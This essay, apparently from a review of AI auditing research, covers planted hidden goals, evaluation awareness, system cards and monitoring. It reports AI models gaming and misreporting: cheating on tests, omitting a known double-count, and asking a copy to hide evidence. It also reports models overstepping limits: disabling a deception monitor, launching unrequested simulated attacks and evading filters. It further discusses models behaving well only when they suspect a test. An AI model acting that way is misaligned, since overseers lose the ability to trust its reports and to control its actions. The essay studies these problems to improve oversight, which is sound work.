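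A black-box tester can sometimes get a model to produce a sample of its training data, which can act as a hint. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

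Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained from documents, perhaps because the model could continue raw text in the style of the documents that had described its behaviour. If so, part of the success of black-box tools comes from the way researchers planted the behaviours. A model that developed a hidden goal naturally might not have been trained on documents describing it.

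Hints, data samples and white-box access are hard to rank because none of these experiments gave the same auditors each of the three in turn. Training data helped a lot wherever auditors could search it or get the model to imitate it. White-box access helped in the hidden-objective game and with the simple secrets, but how much it helped in *AuditBench* depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

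### Finding saboteurs among thousands of transcripts

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and added two harmless versions for comparison. In one transcript, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's check for deception.

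An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the five models. He judged all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs. The agent flagged only one of the three in its own reports and scores. It had produced incriminating transcripts for the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misconduct. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. When sabotage is rare, the worst few transcripts can be much more informative than the average.

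The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, which made the test easier. But the harmless versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to tell apart from them. Three successes are also a small sample. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, an audit that missed 63% of saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

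When a supposed employee ordered one saboteur to release a model without authorisation, the saboteur wrote in its reasoning that the order might be a test, and that refusing might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and a tester who saw only its actions would have counted this as a pass.

### Traces left by the planting

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces that make an audit unrealistically easy. In an early version of Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word experiment, white-box methods worked far better because the training data contained little that was unrelated to the secret, which biased the model's activations towards it. The methods became less effective after the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies the problem across 33 models with planted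 behaviours. Adding an exaggerated version of the change in activations caused by training to a model's calculations often reveals what the training was about.

Szablewski and colleagues examined how much the method of planting matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The strength of the behaviour therefore could not be the main reason if auditors found some versions easier to read than others.

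The training method made a large difference to how hard the models were to interpret. One method mimicked natural training by altering part of the model's original training data instead of adding a separate stage afterwards, and it usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Models that had learned a quirk only by imitating another model's outputs were often harder still. Using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, led to the correct quirk 16.3% of the time for these imitators and 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models.

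Most of the successes also depended on comparing the model with its original version, which is impossible if a hidden goal arose during the main training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, though they tested only models with about a billion parameters.

Training can also fail to plant the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and far more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. The success rates above come from the larger Llama versions, which Sheshadri and colleagues found to show their behaviours more strongly than the untrained model. Still, when an auditor misses a behaviour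 that a model barely has, the test is partly to blame.

### Planted goals and natural ones

In most of these games, the auditors know there is something to find. A developer who doesn't know this may stop looking after a few failed attempts, or mistake a harmless oddity for a hidden goal. The sandbagging and sabotage games partly correct for this by including harmless models, but there were only three in the sandbagging game and two in the sabotage game.

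A more basic difficulty is that most planted behaviours may not involve a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs. A model trained to fail without a password may have learned only a reflex, and the same could be true of Santos-Grueiro's label-switching model and Haralambiev's hostile ones. A system with the goal of passing an audit could adapt to the auditor's methods, which a reflex can't do. Such a system might also be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when to misbehave, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities and leave the question open.

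Researchers who use planted behaviours generally accept these criticisms, but their main reply is that nobody can measure how much an audit misses without knowing what was there to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will best resemble future systems. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include models that learned by imitation and report how strongly each model shows its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is still unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will help them find natural ones.

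Even if planted goals are unrealistic, the results can be informative, provided we know whether planted goals are easier or harder to find than natural ones. If a planted goal is easier to find, an auditor who misses it would probably miss a natural one too. This makes the low success rates in *AuditBench* more worrying than the high ones are reassuring. The same inference doesn't work for the sandbagging game, because the red team designed its models to defeat the auditors, and nobody would have done that for a goal that arose by accident in training. Taylor and colleagues think their game represents a malicious developer better than a goal that emerged by chance.

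A more realistic game would use a model that understands audits and tries to pass them. Treutlein and colleagues propose training their saboteurs to hide their intentions, making the sabotage subtle enough to be mistaken for poor work, and giving the models the ability to recognise artificial tests. If auditors still caught these saboteurs without flagging the harmless models, that would be much stronger evidence that the audit could catch a system with a hidden goal of its own.

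## Observations of frontier models in tests and in use

Developers don't plant goals in the models they release, so auditors of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) have no known goal to check their findings against. Their audits can still show whether the conditions in the proofs hold for current systems. In 2026, models can often tell tests from real use, yet tests still catch them misbehaving. It is harder to settle what developers may conclude from the tests that models pass.

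### Recognising tests

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A model may therefore recognize a test at the end of training that it did not recognize early on.

Newer figures come mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent for its own developer. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs that began normally and in 2.8% of runs that began partway through a record of sabotage, which the model could continue or abandon. The institute attributes these low rates mainly to new methods for making its tests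 realistic.

The institute also measured how well models could recognise its tests when asked to. Given real deployment data and a synthetic imitation of it, Opus 5 could tell which was which 95% of the time.

This accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance d between real and synthetic items. A share 1 − d of each kind comes from a common pool. In a share (1 − d)² of pairs, both items come from that pool, and no one can tell them apart better than chance. The error rate is therefore at least (1 − d)²/2. If the error rate is 5%, (1 − d)² is at most 0.1, so d is at least 0.68.

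| Model | Accuracy on pairs | Smallest distance that allows this accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.47 |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 0.51 |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.68 |

The distance depends on the items, not on which model judges them. If the five models judged similar items, the distance was at least 0.68 for every model, and the older models missed clues that Opus 5 detected.

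The rate of misconduct in use can exceed the rate in tests by as much as this distance. Opus 5 never sabotaged the research in the runs that began normally, but at a distance of 0.68, a model with a perfect test record could still misbehave in about two-thirds of real use. This is a worst case, which assumes the model looks for signs of a test without being asked and acts on them.

When the institute compared its tests with ordinary deployment data instead of imitations, every model could reliably tell the two apart. The institute suspects this was partly because the tests involved higher stakes than everyday work. That clue is of limited use to a misaligned model, because a real opportunity to do serious damage would also involve high stakes.

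### Suspicions that models don't voice

Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can miss suspicions that it doesn't write down. Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions in which another model probed Opus 5 in simulated scenarios, and found that Opus 5 expressed suspicion less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. The company doesn't know why. Opus 5 may have suspected tests less often or written about its suspicions less often.

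Different measures of voiced suspicion can also disagree. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more of it in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, while data from Petri, the automated red-teaming agent, showed less. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

To look for unvoiced suspicion, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into short descriptions. While checking expenses in one task, Opus 5 found a receipt that fell under several rules, so adding up the charges counted it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would point out the overlap. At the same moment, the autoencoder produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

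This example doesn't show how common such thoughts are, because Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its monitors had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The descriptions may also be wrong. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized".

During monitored internal use, outside training, Opus 5 opened a web page in a way its instructions had forbidden. The autoencoder's reading of its activations suggested that it was wondering how a grader would see this. If a model suspects tests as often in real use as in tests, its suspicion doesn't help it tell which one it is in.

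Counting how often models suspect a test, as the 9.8% figure does, isn't enough to estimate the danger from a cautious misaligned model. If that figure captured every suspicion, and a misaligned model misbehaved whenever it suspected nothing, the model would misbehave in about 90% of tests, and testers would catch it immediately. But a more cautious model would behave well by default and misbehave only when it was sure that the situation was real. For that estimate, testers would need to know how often the model reaches that certainty in real use and how often it does so wrongly in tests.

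### Suppressing the awareness

A more direct check is to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common when researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness.

Opus 4.6 may have been behaving slightly better because it recognised the tests, but changing a model's activations can also disturb it in other ways. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty made them confess to misconduct that nobody had trained into them. Researchers can separate the two explanations by suppressing an unrelated concept equally strongly and comparing the results. Even if awareness explains the increase in misbehaviour, a small increase shows only that the part of the awareness researchers suppressed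 had a small effect.

For Opus 5, Anthropic relied mainly on making tests more realistic. It gave the model real software tools on isolated computers and copies of the company's own code. It also built 163 scenarios from real work sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety research. Real tools partly solve the problem with replaying saved inputs, because the computer can respond as it would in real use when the model departs from the record. Anthropic considers it unlikely that evaluation awareness significantly undermined its conclusions.

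The institute's results give that view some support. In runs that began partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos 5 actively continued it 13.6% of the time, while Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 runs. Mythos 5 was nearly as good as Opus 5 at recognising tests, so recognising a test evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in it. The comparison doesn't rule out that Opus 5 made better use of what it recognised. The institute says it can't be confident that good performance in its tests represents behaviour in deployment.

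### A model that cheated on its tests

Tests still find plenty of misbehaviour. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

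METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem. In some tasks, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
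|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them robust. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem honestly. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

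The cheating shows that the model will break the rules of a test in some conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of why. A model might cheat because training rewarded high scores, because it misunderstood what the task allowed, or because a high score served some further aim. METR thinks the rate of cheating can depend on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model's tendencies.

The model concealed some of its misbehaviour, and OpenAI had shared internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found the visible misconduct partly reassuring. It argues that since OpenAI detected and reported these faults, the company would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have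 learned to avoid detection.

This argument is fairly weak as a claim about detection, because catching faults that are easy to see doesn't tell us how often the same monitoring misses faults that are hard to see. *AuditBench* showed how much one method's success rate can vary from one behaviour to another. The argument is stronger as a claim about training. OpenAI had refrained from training the model against its written reasoning, since such training would have given the model an incentive to conceal its intentions there. If training had nonetheless taught the model to conceal its faults well, we would expect to see fewer of them. The faults we do see are therefore some evidence that the model hadn't learned to hide everything, though they don't tell us whether it hides some things.

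### Two tests that ranked the same models differently

The findings on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, show how much a result can depend on the test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, contrasts OpenAI's own figures with independent findings in the model's system card. The outside testers had seen Astra attempt simulated attacks on the people who maintain widely used software. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the AI Security Institute's rates for such attacks, which nobody had requested and which hit targets outside the assignment.

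| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute: model completed an unrequested attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks far safer than Sol in the first row and far more dangerous in the second. If Astra had gone out of bounds as often in OpenAI's test as in the institute's, the chance of it staying in bounds in all of ten runs would have been only about 3%. Unless OpenAI ran very few trials, the two tests must have differed in some way that affected the model's behavior. A developer who saw only the first row might reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

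The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The 29.2% therefore describes how the model behaved in that simulation, not how often the released product carries out attacks. The result still shows that Astra does not always stay within its assignment.

The test doesn't reveal the goal behind Astra's attacks. Astra may have been trying to finish its task by any means, or it may have misread the limits. It may also have realised that the targets were simulated and concluded that attacking them would harm nobody. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in use, as well as better. Testers could narrow down the explanations by changing one condition at a time. For instance, if Astra still attacked when this could not help with the task, eagerness to finish would not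 explain the attacks.

### Acting on a failure

A developer can decide against releasing a model because it sometimes exceeds its authority, without knowing what goal it is pursuing. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

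If a developer retrains a model that has failed a test, the model may learn to hide the fault from later tests. Suppose each round of retraining has a 40% chance of removing the fault, a 50% chance of leaving it visible and a 10% chance of only teaching the model to hide it. A developer who retrains until the model passes will end up with a hidden fault one time in five, because half of all rounds lead to a pass and a fifth of those passes come from hiding the fault. The developer can reduce this risk by holding back some tests and using them only once, at the end. METR raises the same concern about repeated training, and says outsiders can't rule out the problem with ordinary pre-release tests because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

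### What "very low" risk means

For Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that alignment risk is "very low", though higher than for its models before Mythos Preview. The rating concerns the chance that misaligned actions by its models will substantially contribute to significant harm. That is a claim about harm in use, not about the models' goals. The evidence behind the rating is more varied:

| Finding about Opus 5 | What it concerns | Source of the evidence |
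|---|---|---|
| Better alignment scores than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures | Behaviour in tests | About 3,200 sessions, with Mythos 5 as judge |
| Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Behaviour in internal use, plus some tests | Automated monitoring |
| No clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals | Goals | AI summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes |
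| Completed a harmful side task unnoticed in about 4–5% of attempts on one benchmark and under 1% on another | Ability to evade monitoring | Tests that instructed the model to do so |

Only the third finding, that a search found nothing clear, is directly about goals. Claude models read about 400 of the training transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. The review relied on summaries of the other transcripts. In the sabotage experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, an automated agent lost the evidence against two of three saboteurs when it summarised its transcripts, so this search could have missed a lot.

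Anthropic also says that the attempts to get around restrictions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. This is a reasonable interpretation, since the actions helped with the task. But the actions alone can't establish it, because a model with an independent goal might also try to complete its tasks if success earned it more trust.

Unlike the other evidence, the evidence about ability doesn't depend on knowing what the model wants. If a model can't evade a monitor when someone tells it to, it probably can't do so for reasons of its own. This assumes the model tries its best in the test. To check for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic examined 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. An automated grader flagged 18 as at least slightly strange. In 16 of these, the model had noticed a way to gain extra points and declined to use it because it considered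 that cheating. Anthropic saw no underperformance that would have affected the results. Such a check could easily miss a model like Cedar, whose deliberate errors in the sandbagging game looked like honest mistakes.

Much of the rating also depends on comparison with other models. Anthropic gives Opus 5 the same rating as Fable 5 because it is no more capable overall and appears no worse aligned. That rating in turn updates an earlier assessment of Mythos Preview. Building on an earlier assessment saves work when that assessment is sound, but any mistake in it carries over to the later models.

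The rating has also stayed the same while evaluation awareness varied. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of awareness in Opus 4.8 and found that Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than earlier models. Both models were rated "very low", as was Opus 5, which voiced it less. This is defensible if the rating rests mostly on other evidence, but then it is unclear how much awareness it would take to change the rating. Readers can't work this out from the wording, because "very low" isn't a number. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card summary that had described the risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" to match the "very low" in the card's body, and readers had no way to tell how far apart the two ratings were.

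*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. One objection is that the judging models came mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The objection also applies to Opus 5, since other Claude models questioned Opus 5, scored its behaviour and summarised its training. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review its draft alignment assessment, and Mythos 5 pointed out two shortfalls, including missing coverage of how Opus 5 manages other AI agents. That review was evidently useful but not independent of the other judgements.

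### Arguments that don't rely on tests alone

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out its reasoning as separate claims that correspond closely to the parts of Bayes' theorem. The first concerns the prior probability of a bad goal, based on earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models even on purpose. The second is the test result, that the alignment assessment found "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The third is that the model could not have undermined the assessment, meaning that a misaligned model would probably have failed it.

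The second claim depends on the third for its value, and progress in AI threatens the third claim most directly. The report supports the third claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. As models become more reliable, a clean assessment provides less evidence unless the tests improve too.

The report resembles a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases that add containment and monitoring to the evidence from tests. Containment limits what a system can reach, and monitoring is meant to detect misconduct while the system works. Both can reduce harm even if nobody knows the system's goals.

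Suppose that after all its tests a developer still thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal and will try to do serious damage. Suppose also that monitoring stops 99% of attempts. If the developer withdraws the model after the first attempt it catches, the chance of damage is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But if the developer dismisses each caught attempt as an innocent error and the model makes 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and the overall chance of damage is about 1 in 160. The benefit of monitoring therefore depends heavily on what the developer does after catching something, which is hard to decide when innocent errors cause most alarms.

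The 99% figure also needs evidence, which comes mainly from tests like those in the last row of the table above. In the second of those benchmarks, the monitor could read the model's reasoning. If models learned to keep their plans out of that text, the figure could be much too optimistic. Unlike tests, monitoring observes the system in real use, so no one has to imitate the situations that matter. But a system that knows about the monitor can still wait for a situation that the monitor handles badly.

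### Counting what nobody caught

Most of these figures are developers' reports on their own models, and the outside evidence has limits too. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

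Even honest reports would count only the misconduct that someone detected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and a similar comparison can estimate how many incidents went undetected. Suppose one monitor finds 100 incidents, a second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The first monitor found half of the second's incidents, so it probably finds about half of all incidents. The total would then be about 200. The two lists together contain 140, so about 60 would have gone undetected.

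Developers could use this method to estimate how much ordinary misconduct their monitoring misses, provided that the two monitors don't tend to miss the same incidents. Monitors built from models of the same family probably do, which would make the estimate too low. The method can't detect a hidden goal that has not yet affected behaviour, because such a goal has produced no incidents for either monitor to find.
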